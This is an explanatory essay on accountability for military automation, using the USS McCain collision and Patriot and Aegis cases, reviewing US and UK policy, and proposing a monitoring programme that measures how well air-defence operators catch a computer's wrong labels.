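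## Duties of developers and militaries: the USS McCain collision and the rules now in force

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The helmsman had reported that he could not steer. The steering worked, but a sailor at the next console had control of it without knowing. The crew was steering through touchscreens, and the accident involved no weapon or robotic military system, but it is an unusually well documented example of a navy and a developer giving operators controls they did not understand.

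### How the crew lost the steering

Northrop Grumman developed the touchscreen system, which allowed as few as three sailors to stand watch on the bridge. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for ProPublica, report that the system issued 63 alerts in August 2017, mostly about steering. The captain, Alfredo Sanchez, no longer trusted it, and after another false alarm at about 4:35 a.m. he ordered the crew to use backup manual mode, which he believed gave more direct control.

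Normally, sailors at two stations must both act before steering passes from one to the other. Backup mode removes this safeguard and lets one station take the steering by itself, so that a crew can still steer if an attack destroys the bridge.

Sanchez then saw that the helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, was struggling to manage steering and speed together. He told another sailor, Dontrius Mitchell, to take over the speed at the neighbouring console. Several things went wrong in quick succession:

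1. Steering moved to Mitchell's console as well. The sailors there denied touching the control, but investigators concluded that somebody had probably taken the steering from that console by mistake.
2. At 5:20:39, Bordeaux called out a loss of steering. Both men's screens named the console in control, but only in a small box of green text.
3. The transfer had unlinked the throttles of the two propellers. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, Mitchell slowed only the left one. Professional Mariner gives the resulting speeds as 44 and 87 revolutions per minute, a difference that pulled the ship to the left.
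4. An officer told sailors at the rear of the ship to take the steering. Control passed back and forth between them and the bridge, and the rudder briefly swung hard left, towards the tanker.

The ships collided three minutes and 19 seconds after Bordeaux's call.

A large red button at Bordeaux's console could have returned the steering to him, though he and many others in the crew thought it sent control to the rear station. Pressing it was the first step in the emergency procedure, but according to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, the officer in charge of the watch told him to go on to the next step. Accounts differ on whether anyone on the bridge pressed it later. Professional Mariner says nobody did, while Miller and colleagues say a sailor pressed it at about 5:23, hoping to help the rear station, and instead took the steering away from it.

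Sanchez trusted the machine too little, so automation bias is the wrong name for what happened. Months of false alarms had given him good reason to distrust it, but he and his crew did not know what they lost by switching modes.

### What the investigators blamed

In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, named the Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause of the collision, saying it had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The board also found that the touchscreen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision" (PassageMaker reproduces the full list of findings). Physical throttles would have let a sailor see and feel whether the propellers were set to the same speed, as Task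 & Purpose explains.

The sailors were poorly trained. Two of the three handling the transfer had come from a cruiser with different controls, and Soule reports that Sanchez signed one man's qualification on the day he arrived. Sailors could qualify without showing that they could transfer control between consoles. The chief petty officer responsible for teaching them had received at most an hour of instruction. The 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24.

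Sanchez and the chief petty officer pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, and the Navy removed five senior commanders above Sanchez. Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone who had developed or deployed the system. Yet the Navy's investigators said nobody had clearly explained the system's "known vulnerabilities" to crews.

Responsibility for the design was unclear from the start. In USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019), Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, said that shipbuilders had a lot of say over bridges because no particular Navy specification covered them. When the Navy surveyed its crews after the collision, they most often asked for physical throttles. The Navy planned to start installing them in 2020, and DVIDS's *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control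 System Physical Throttle Training Summit* describes later training for destroyer crews.

The Navy also ordered destroyer captains to split control of steering and speed between two sailors, as Sanchez had. The NTSB recommended using the system's backup mode only in emergencies, which addresses the missing safeguard more directly.

### Ding's theory

If the Navy had surveyed its crews ten years earlier, it might have learned the same thing before installing the touchscreens. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, develops this point into a general theory in *Machine Failing*. Military software usually follows a "waterfall" process, in which officials write the requirements and a company then designs, builds and tests the product in sequence. Operators have little influence until near the end. Ding argues that this makes accidents more likely in three ways.

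The first is confusing controls. John Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied Patriot, recalled an early interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent so much on it.

Developers may also fail to learn how people will use a system. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia. A timing error in its software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it.

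Finally, testers may find a fault when it is too late or too expensive to change the design. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70% to 90% of the decisions that affected safety were made in the earliest design stage.

The two older theories of accidents concentrate on what happens after a military starts using a system. All three find some support in the McCain collision:

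| Theory | Why accidents happen | Who could prevent them | Evidence from the McCain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Parts of a complex system interact unexpectedly, and there is too little time to recover | Perhaps nobody, while the system stays so complex | Steering and throttle errors combined in a crowded strait |
| High reliability | The organisation lacks experience, good habits or a willingness to learn | The military unit and its commanders | A tired crew with little training |
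| Ding's software theory | Developers hear from operators too late | Procurement officials and companies | The Navy did not consult its own experts on human factors when modernising the controls |

The theories also lead to different advice. A normal-accident theorist would simplify the bridge or slow events down, while a high-reliability theorist would train the crew better and let experienced sailors depart from procedure. Ding points out that Sanchez departed from normal procedure by choosing backup mode, and that this made the ship less safe. This is a fair criticism of relying on experience alone, but high-reliability theorists would expect people to understand a procedure before departing from it.

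### Four cases

Ding's best evidence on the Vincennes comes from Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis. Jaffe had served in combat on ships with earlier versions of such a system. In the mid-1970s he argued for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and "wound up literally screaming" at his boss about it. He says the Navy's review of the software requirements amounted to one meeting of a few hours. More than a decade later, the Vincennes crew reported a climbing airliner as descending.

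Jaffe's indicator might have helped, but the captain might well have fired even if he had known the correct altitude.

Patriot's record fits the theory in a different way. Tests had already shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, the error that led it to shoot down a British Tornado in 2003, but nobody corrected the problem or included it in operator training. Early feedback can't prevent such accidents if officials are free to ignore it. Ding accepts that the false track behind the F/A-18 shootdown fits normal-accident theory better, because it arose from an interaction that developers would have struggled to foresee.

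The McCain collision is the strongest evidence for Ding's argument, but it also shows a risk in his remedy. He favours "agile" development, in which engineers release software in small steps and revise it as users respond. Northrop Grumman kept improving the navigation system for years, so the controls differed from ship to ship. The manual aboard the McCain was three years out of date. Frequent improvements can therefore create new errors unless training and instructions keep up.

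Ding's fourth case is a success. In August 2021 the US Air Force helped fly more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days. It scheduled arrivals and departures with software from Kessel Run, its in-house developer, which repeatedly revised its tools with users. The number of flights overloaded the program and caused an outage. Within 12 hours, engineers had made several repairs using feedback from the people planning the flights. The military planned and directed 2,627 flights during the operation.

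This case shows that close contact with users can make repairs faster. It is weaker evidence that such contact prevents accidents, because the software did fail and Ding describes only one mission. A scheduling error could have sent an aircraft up without refuelling support, which is serious, but the program was not used to identify missiles on radar. Ding acknowledges these limits and doubts that constant software releases would suit nuclear command systems.

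The choice of cases is a larger problem. If nearly all military software of the period came from a waterfall process, nearly all accidents involving software would trace back to one, even if the process were harmless. To test the theory, researchers would need to compare accident rates across many programmes that did and did not involve operators early, adjusting for how dangerous each system's job was. Still, Jaffe's warning and the ignored Patriot tests came before the accidents, so they cannot be dismissed as hindsight.

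The US Congress's audit office found in *Improving Warfighter Engagement and Tools for Operational Testing* (2026) that Navy policy still does not ensure that organisations representing operators consistently take part in the teams that plan tests.

### What the US directive requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, deals with several of these failures. The text of January 2023, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, divides the work among many offices:

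| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Military services | Test weapons realistically, design clear interfaces, certify that operators have been trained, and watch for changes that call for new tests |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Oversee standards for testing during development |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | Oversee standards for realistic tests, set standards for collecting data in service, and judge whether the weapons it oversees meet test standards |
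| Commanders of operations | Use each weapon in ways that fit its design, testing and operator training |
| Senior Pentagon officials | Approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding |

The table omits companies because the directive binds only organisations within the Pentagon. A developer's duties depend on its contract and on other laws. If the contract omits a duty, such as telling crews about known faults, officials cannot use the directive to enforce that duty directly against the company.

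The directive requires an interface to be easy for trained operators to understand, give clear feedback on the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It gives the example of showing which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. The McCain's controls would probably have failed on all of these points, but the directive covers only weapons systems, so it would not have applied to them. It also excludes unarmed vehicles, which apparently leaves out drone boats like the one that capsized a towboat in California.

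**Testing and retesting.** Weapons must go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. After the first operational tests, developers and the military must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. If an update creates a new operating state, such as a new automatic mode, DOT&E can require tests of how the weapon behaves in that state. A change to how the weapon moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system.

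The services must regularly review whether their training helps operators and commanders understand what the weapon can and cannot do. They must also monitor changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that could make earlier test results unreliable.

Many defensive weapons are exempt from senior review, the strictest part of the policy. The exemption covers supervised weapons that defend a base or crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks and select only objects as targets. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx can all do this job. The ordinary testing and training rules still apply to them, but a useful requirement applies only in the senior review, where officials must check that somebody is monitoring changes in how people use the weapon. The order that put Patriot launchers on standby in 2003 was such a change, and it contributed to the loss of the F/A-18.

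The directive never mentions automation bias, and it does not specifically require anyone to measure how many of the machine's errors operators catch. A service could therefore certify that its crews have had the right training without knowing whether it worked. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, though not the testing rules. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't easily judge how the rules work in practice.

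These rules may soon change, or may already have changed. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update and requires a review every year. The update was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid revision could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited operators' ability to use their judgment.

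### Software that only recommends targets

The directive covers a target-recognition program built into a missile launcher, but it does not clearly cover the same program on a planner's computer, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. Maven, the American targeting software, appears to be excluded because any attack uses a separate weapon.

This made some sense when the main worry was a weapon choosing its own targets, but a planner who approves a bad recommendation can kill as many people as a battery crew that accepts a bad label. CSIS, a Washington research institute, wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* proposes a narrower update that would clarify where AI that plans or advises belongs, and how specific a group of targets must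 be before a person can approve it as a group. For example, if an operator sends drones to attack a particular tank formation and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for each tank.

The broad definition could bring ordinary maps and intelligence databases under rules written for missiles, and senior officials would not have time to review them all. A sensible compromise would be to apply the testing, interface, training and monitoring rules to any software that recommends specific targets, and require senior review only for weapons that can attack by themselves.

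### Britain, the Political Declaration and the UN

Britain's rules already have a wider scope. JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI throughout defence and not only in weapons, so it includes software that only recommends targets. It makes senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for AI and requires teams to manage a system's risks throughout its life. Its breadth is also a weakness, because the same policy has to suit both office software and missiles, and much depends on how strictly each team applies it.

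The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but it is not legally binding. Training is also a limited remedy, since it did not reduce errors of omission in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues.

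Governments have discussed binding rules at the UN for over a decade. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* set 2026 as the target for a treaty banning weapons that operate without human control. Just Security reported in July 2026 that states had made modest progress but not met the core goals, partly because they disagreed about definitions. An expert group has been negotiating a draft that calls for human judgment and control suited to the circumstances. The group works by consensus, so any one government can block a text. It was due to report to a conference in November 2026, but it is unclear what that conference agreed.

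Even a successful treaty might do little to prevent failures like those on the McCain and the Gettysburg, because a rule requiring human control of weapons does not make their displays readable or their IFF reliable. National policy and contracts would still have to set detailed duties for testing and repair.

### Fewer independent testers

The US directive gives much of the checking to DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He said a review had found redundant work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

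Some duplication probably did exist, since each service also tests its own weapons. But DOT&E is more independent because it does not run the programme, while a service that has promised a weapon by a certain date has a strong reason to accept a marginal result. Cutting testers from DOT&E may therefore remove more protection than cutting the same number from a service.

Despite the cuts, the office criticised Aegis in its report for the 2025 fiscal year, but that is poor evidence of how many programmes it can still examine closely. Its workload is likely to grow, because military software now changes faster and each significant change may need another test.

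### Certification or speed

A stricter system would require an independent body to certify that ordinary operators could use a weapon safely before a military bought it in quantity. Developers would then have a reason to listen to operators early, since a confusing interface could lose them the sale. Certification would also have helped the McCain's crew, who received the new controls before anyone had shown that sailors could perform basic tasks with them.

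The Pentagon has been trying to move faster. In July, Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). New guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September (Harper 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Later that month, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to address a purchasing system that lags behind technology (Oliverio 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). In November, he issued guidance to shorten the approval process for weapons that destroy drones (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

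Delays in supplying weapons or correcting software can also kill people. The three soldiers at Tower 22 died at a base that had requested but not received a weapon that could shoot down drones. A faster software update might have saved the 28 soldiers killed at Dhahran. A certification body that took months to approve each correction would leave crews using software with known faults.

Certification can catch common problems more easily than rare ones. Suppose that one crew in ten would make a serious mistake when transferring control between consoles. If 20 crews try it, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Such a test might take a few weeks. But to show with 95% confidence that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one friendly aircraft in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 trials without an error. For one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000. A major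 software change could then make the old results unreliable.

Certification is therefore good at catching confusing controls, but it can't be relied on to rule out rare errors, which militaries have to look for [once the weapon is in service]. The case for certification is strongest for a short, compulsory test with ordinary crews, repeated whenever an update changes what they see or do. Urgent corrections could go out after a quicker check that they have not broken any safety features, with the full test to follow. The defence analyst Eric Lofgren, whom Ding quotes, suggests that the Navy should also have limited the risk by trying its new bridge on smaller ships and improving it with their crews before putting it on larger ones.

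## A shared monitoring programme for a system in service

Tests before a weapon enters service can't show how its operators will behave after a year of correct labels, or whether they will notice when a data link starts to fail, so someone has to keep measuring both while the weapon is in use. The developer and the military have to share this work, because the developer can measure how often the software mislabels a track, while the military can measure what its operators do with the labels.

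This programme is designed for an imaginary air-defence battery with 15 operators and a computer that labels tracks and recommends engagements. Several parts already exist in air defence, aviation or airport security, but there is no public evidence that any armed force runs all of them together. The intervals and thresholds are proposals that a real battery would have to adjust.

### The battery's routine

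| When | What happens | Who is responsible | Existing practice or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the time | The system logs tracks, labels, IFF replies, alarms, changes of mode and operators' actions | Developer builds the log; battery keeps it | Logs exist, as on the Vincennes in 1988; a format that both sides can read is a proposal |
| Each shift | Crew query an aircraft they know is friendly, and list the equipment that is down | Shift leader | IFF checks exist, as over Iraq after 1994; scoring the list is a proposal |
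| Each week | Operators work through simulated tracks, a few of them with wrong labels | Training officer | Simulators exist; regular scored tests with wrong labels are a proposal |
| Each month | A small group reviews scores, faults and near misses | An officer from outside the battery, with the developer's engineer | Proposal |
| Each quarter | An outside team runs unannounced tests in the simulator | Independent testers | Airports have covert tests; this version is a proposal |
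| After each update | Crews repeat the tests before using the new version | Independent testers | US policy requires checks on safety features; measuring what crews catch is a proposal |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight in a similar way. Some people correct single outputs as they appear, others look for patterns over weeks and change the software or the working methods, and compliance staff enforce rules and contracts. When Gaube, Langer and colleagues tried their planning template on an AI hiring system, they found a risk that its two official overseers would each leave the job to the other. This is a good reason to name one responsible person for every step.

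The monthly review needs rules for what to do about a bad result:

- **Retraining.** An operator who catches 12 or fewer of 20 wrong labels in a quarter gets extra practice and a retest.
- **A software or display fix.** If more than half the operators miss the same wrong label, or crews keep silencing the same alarm, the developer has to investigate. When most competent people make the same mistake, retraining them one by one is unlikely to cure it.
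- **Withdrawal.** If the computer labels a real friendly aircraft as hostile, or a stop control fails, the commander takes the battery out of automatic mode until somebody has found the cause. A shift that is down to one working source of identification does the same, and calls for a voice check before firing at an unknown track whenever there is time.

Withdrawal should usually be partial, because a battery that cannot fire leaves people undefended. The Air Force took that risk with Patriot after the F/A-18 loss in 2003. A commander could stop relying on one type of label, such as "anti-radiation missile", and keep the defence against ballistic missiles running. Gaube and colleagues give a medical example, in which a clinical lead suspends an AI tool only for the conditions it gets wrong and reports the problem to the vendor.

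### Wrong labels caught and right labels rejected

Two figures measure how well operators check the machine: the share of its wrong labels they catch, and the share of its right labels they reject. Militaries could more easily count how often operators override the computer, but that figure is misleading on its own. In this invented example, two crews have the same override rate:

| | Crew A | Crew B |
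|---|---|---|
| Labels seen | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labels overridden | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| Wrong labels caught, out of 20 | 16 (80%) | 2 (10%) |
| Right labels rejected, out of 980 | 4 (0.4%) | 18 (1.8%) |
| Mistakes after checking | 8 | 36 |

Crew A cuts the machine's 20 mistakes to eight. Crew B would end up with fewer mistakes if it never overrode the machine. A falling override rate is also hard to interpret, because the software may have improved or the crew may have stopped checking. In ordinary operation, nobody knows at the time which labels are wrong. Seeded tests solve this problem because the testers insert the errors themselves and know where they are.

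Researchers have often used the weaker measures too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who receive advice from AI. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched their answers after seeing its advice. Neither figure shows whether the advice was right.

Agreement alone also doesn't show reliance, because an operator who accepts a label may have identified the aircraft independently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first judgment matches the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore examines only cases where the two differ. It defines over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people switch to, and under-reliance as the share of right advice that they do not switch to.

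The battery can collect these figures by having operators label some simulated tracks before they see the computer's label. This avoids the scoring problem in the West Point study. But asking for a first judgment makes people more careful, so most of the tests should show the label straight away, as the weapon does.

The battery also needs to know how well its operators identify the same tracks without the computer. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) call people over-reliant only when they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. If operators cannot recognise a friendly jet even without a misleading label, they need better information or training, because automation bias is not the cause of their error.

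### Joint misses

To find out whether a second checker adds much protection, testers give both checkers the same wrong labels and count how many get past both of them. Suppose that in 1,000 seeded tests, one checker misses 80 and the other misses 100. If their misses are independent, the expected number of joint misses is:

1,000 × 0.08 × 0.10 = 8

Both checkers would be expected to miss about eight of the 1,000 errors, though chance could easily produce five or 12 shared misses. Fifty would show that something is making the two fail together. The second checker would then catch only 30 of the first one's 80 misses, rather than the 72 expected if they failed independently. The pair would let 5% of the errors through, about six times the expected 0.8%.

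Two checkers may miss the same tests because they share a faulty display, had the same training, or one habitually defers to the other. Some tests may also be so much harder than others that everybody misses them. Testers can separate these explanations by comparing tests of similar difficulty, then giving the second checker a different source of information, such as a radio call to the pilot. If joint misses then fall sharply, the shared display was probably the cause.

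In other kinds of checking, two checkers often miss the same thing. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites laboratory research in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first.

The same count works for equipment. The log can show how often IFF, the data link and the radar were each unavailable, and how often two were down together. If each of two sources is out for 5% of the time and their failures are independent, both should be out together for 0.25% of the time, or about 22 hours a year. A total of 200 hours would be a reason to look for a shared power supply or shared software.

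### Slow responses, silenced alarms and unknown faults

For each alarm, the log records how long the crew took to acknowledge it and how long they took to act. An average can hide the dangerous cases, so reviewers should also look at the slowest 5% of responses and at every alarm that nobody answered.

Experts can be very slow to notice the unexpected. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) cites a study of expert air traffic controllers whose average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. An operator who takes that long would notice a problem too late to stop a battery that fires within ten seconds of detecting a target, and more training may not make operators fast enough.

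The collision Homendy's agency investigated also shows why reviewers should record workload. On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. No robotic military system was involved. One controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, though enough staff were available to divide the work. He later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" some minutes before the collision, when he had about ten aircraft. By 90 seconds before it, he had 12. The tower's procedures did not tell controllers when to ask for relief. A battery could require a second person to take over some tracks once an operator has a set number.

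Whenever somebody silences an alarm, the log should record who did it, for how long and why. On the USS Stark, such a record would have given the developer a reason to redesign the missile alarm, and the officer in charge would have known that it was silenced.

The cheapest measure is a pencil-and-paper check at the start of a shift. The shift leader lists from memory which systems are out of action, and the training officer compares the list with the maintenance log. A leader who names three of four faults scores 75%. On the Gettysburg, this check could have shown within minutes that the new watch did not know about the IFF malfunction.

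A drone unit would take other measurements, such as how long an operator takes to notice that a vehicle has left its route and then to stop it. Its simulated tests should include several vehicles failing at once. Crews should also try the real stop command regularly, in a clear area and with a weak radio link.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose that operators try a stop control 300 times and it works every time. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be:

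0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

The true rate is therefore probably below 1%. As a rule of thumb, after *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. One failure in the 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6%. These estimates assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Pressing the same button 300 times in calm conditions reveals little about how the system behaves when its radio link is jammed.

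Measuring catch rates accurately also takes many tests. The table shows how precisely a battery could estimate its operators' true catch rate if they caught 80% of the seeded errors.

| Seeded errors | Caught | Likely range of the true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 300 | 240 | 75% to 84% |

If each of the 15 operators sees 20 wrong labels in a quarter, the battery gets 300 results. That is enough for a fairly good estimate for the battery, but a poor one for any single operator. If all the operators see the same 20 errors, the range for the battery will be wider than the one in the table, because one unusually hard track could lower all 15 scores.

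The retraining threshold of 12 allows for this uncertainty. An operator who really catches 80% of errors has about a 3% chance of scoring 12 or lower, while one who catches only half has about an 87% chance. With 60 individual results a year, about two good operators might be given practice they don't need. This would be unacceptable if a low score could end a career, but it is acceptable if the only consequence is an afternoon in the simulator.

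Comparing two versions of the software takes more testing. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an update has cut the catch rate from 80% to 70%, testers need about 290 seeded errors before the update and 290 after it. A single battery could take three months to complete each set, so batteries with the same software should pool their results. Pooling is even more useful for measuring joint misses, because 300 individual results make only 150 paired tests.

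### Seeded tests at airports

Airport security has long used seeded tests. X-ray machines project false images of guns and bombs onto pictures of real bags, and screeners get immediate feedback when they spot one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

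The method depends on realistic images. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 images. The screeners judged that 34% either looked wrong, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The proportion was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for images projected onto bags. Screeners might learn to spot the fakes without getting better at finding weapons. A battery's operators could likewise learn to spot seeded tracks if every one appeared suddenly at the same distance, so testers should build the tracks from recordings of real flights.

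Seeded tests may improve performance as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters on a screen and added trials that always contained a target. In an experiment with 81 people, the share of ordinary targets found rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. Most of the gain was for the letter seeded often, where the share found rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the letter seeded rarely, the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% could have been chance.

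A battery that tests its operators only with jets mislabelled as missiles may therefore make them better only at catching that error. It should vary the errors and promptly tell operators what they missed. Becker and colleagues found that people who received feedback did better overall, and that without it people got no better at detecting the letter that was rarely seeded.

The evidence for adding known targets is mixed. In two small experiments, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* added enough of them that 44% of the images contained one. People then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not clearly improve. The equivalent in a battery would be operators who catch more wrong labels but also reject more correct ones, so the programme has to measure both.

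Becker and colleagues also cite research in which detection improved at airports that had adopted projected images, compared with airports that had not. This evidence is closer to real work than tests using letters on a screen, though the airports may have differed in other ways. Screeners must also find weapons themselves, whereas a battery's operators decide whether to overrule a computer. The airport results therefore support using seeded tests but do not show how much those tests would reduce automation bias.

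They also suggest that the battery's scores will overstate how well operators catch errors in service. If 2% of the labels are wrong in the simulator and only 0.1% are wrong in service, operators see errors 20 times as often in the tests as at work, and will probably be more alert to them in the tests.

### Incident reports and the Washington collision

Seeded tests include only errors that somebody has thought of. Reports from operators can reveal others, if they are willing to admit mistakes. Aviation has several reporting systems that encourage this by keeping reporters' names confidential or limiting punishment.

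These systems contained clear warnings before the Washington collision. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, found an average of more than 18 reports a year of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. The reports described problems that later contributed to the accident, such as combined controller positions and helicopters flying too high.

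Radar and other automatic tracking data showed far more encounters, with helicopters and aeroplanes coming within 500 feet of each other 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. People apparently reported only a minority of these, although the comparison is rough because "close call" had no standard definition. A battery needs both automatic logs, to count every friendly aircraft briefly labelled hostile, and operator reports, to explain why nobody noticed the error.

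The Army's safety system contained no reports of near misses or hazards from the area. Price attributes this partly to limited participation in voluntary reporting. The Army also had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know how often they broke the altitude limits. A lack of reports may mean that nothing has gone wrong or that nobody is reporting, and a reviewer should assume that nobody is reporting until the log shows otherwise.

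Price also found that people in the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety problems. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the FAA failed to act in time on its data or on recommendations from local controllers. The reports were a good source of warnings, but they could not prevent an accident unless somebody had to respond to them.

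A battery's rules could deal with these failures fairly simply. Operators who promptly report an honest mistake would face no punishment, though the protection would not cover sabotage, deliberate violations or hiding evidence. The rules would define near misses in advance, such as a hostile label on a friendly aircraft or a launcher made ready by mistake. The monthly group would answer every report within 30 days and tell the person who filed it what had changed. Batteries may get some of this structure anyway, because a 2024 Army directive requires a new safety management system, with full compliance by the end of 2030.

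### Interface changes that reduce over-reliance

If operators often accept wrong labels, the developer can change what the system shows them and when. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people generally relied on AI more appropriately when they had to decide before seeing its advice or could get a second opinion. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect, and neither did explanations based on similar examples or on the features the AI had used. These results are tentative because each rests on only a few studies, and 20 of the 22 studies reviewed used novices.

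*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI programs that check software, reports from earlier research on people that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This favours short, checkable facts over a paragraph of reasoning. Next to the label "missile", the screen could show whether the object is climbing, when the last valid IFF reply arrived and which identification sources are working.

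Asking the operator to decide first takes a few seconds, which the Stark's crew could have spared but a crew with six seconds between detection and firing could not. The developer could therefore limit the extra step to unknown tracks beyond a set distance.

The battery should assess any change by how many wrong labels operators catch and how many right ones they reject. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested a new display for people who check the work of AI agents. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, so a developer who measured only speed and confidence would have overrated it.

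### From a fault report to a retest

Suppose that the computer labels a friendly helicopter as a cruise missile for 20 seconds before an operator corrects it. The developer and the military could then divide the work like this:

1. On the same day, the operator files a report, and the shift leader saves the log and warns the next shift. The military alerts other batteries that use the same software.
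2. Within three days, the developer tries to reproduce the error from the log. It reports which versions are affected and suggests a way to work around the fault.
3. The military decides whether to restrict the weapon in the meantime, because it is responsible for both the friendly aircraft and the people the battery defends.
4. The developer writes a correction. Independent testers replay old tracks as well as the new one, to make sure that the correction has not caused other errors.
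5. Operators try the new version in the simulator and learn what has changed before the battery starts using it. The helicopter's track joins the library of seeded tests.

An urgent correction might go out after step 4, with the operators' full test to follow.

Contracts have to provide for shared monitoring, since US policy on autonomous weapons does not bind companies directly. A lack of usable data helped to delay the Tornado inquiry, so the military needs the right to read and copy the logs without the developer's software, and to share them with investigators and allies. The developer needs prompt access to the parts of the log that relate to a fault.

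Contracts should also require the developer to give operators a plain list of known faults, including the ones it does not plan to fix. The military's own software offices should have the same duty, given Eyer's account of the undisclosed faults on the Gettysburg.

An update should come with training as well as written notes. Kahn and colleagues describe Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023, after an investigation into crashes involving its driver-assistance system. Tesla sent the cars new software with more prominent warnings to keep drivers attentive, but it provided no training, and drivers did not have to read the summary of the update. The US road-safety regulator opened a new investigation the following April. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, and that developers explain any departure from a familiar design to people who know the old one.

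*The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), a statement by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, goes further and urges the US Congress to ban AI from critical uses such as defence unless tests show, among other things, that the people supervising it can detect and respond to its errors. A complete ban would be hard to apply to air defences that already protect people, but passing the test is a sensible condition for each major update.

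### Objections to the programme

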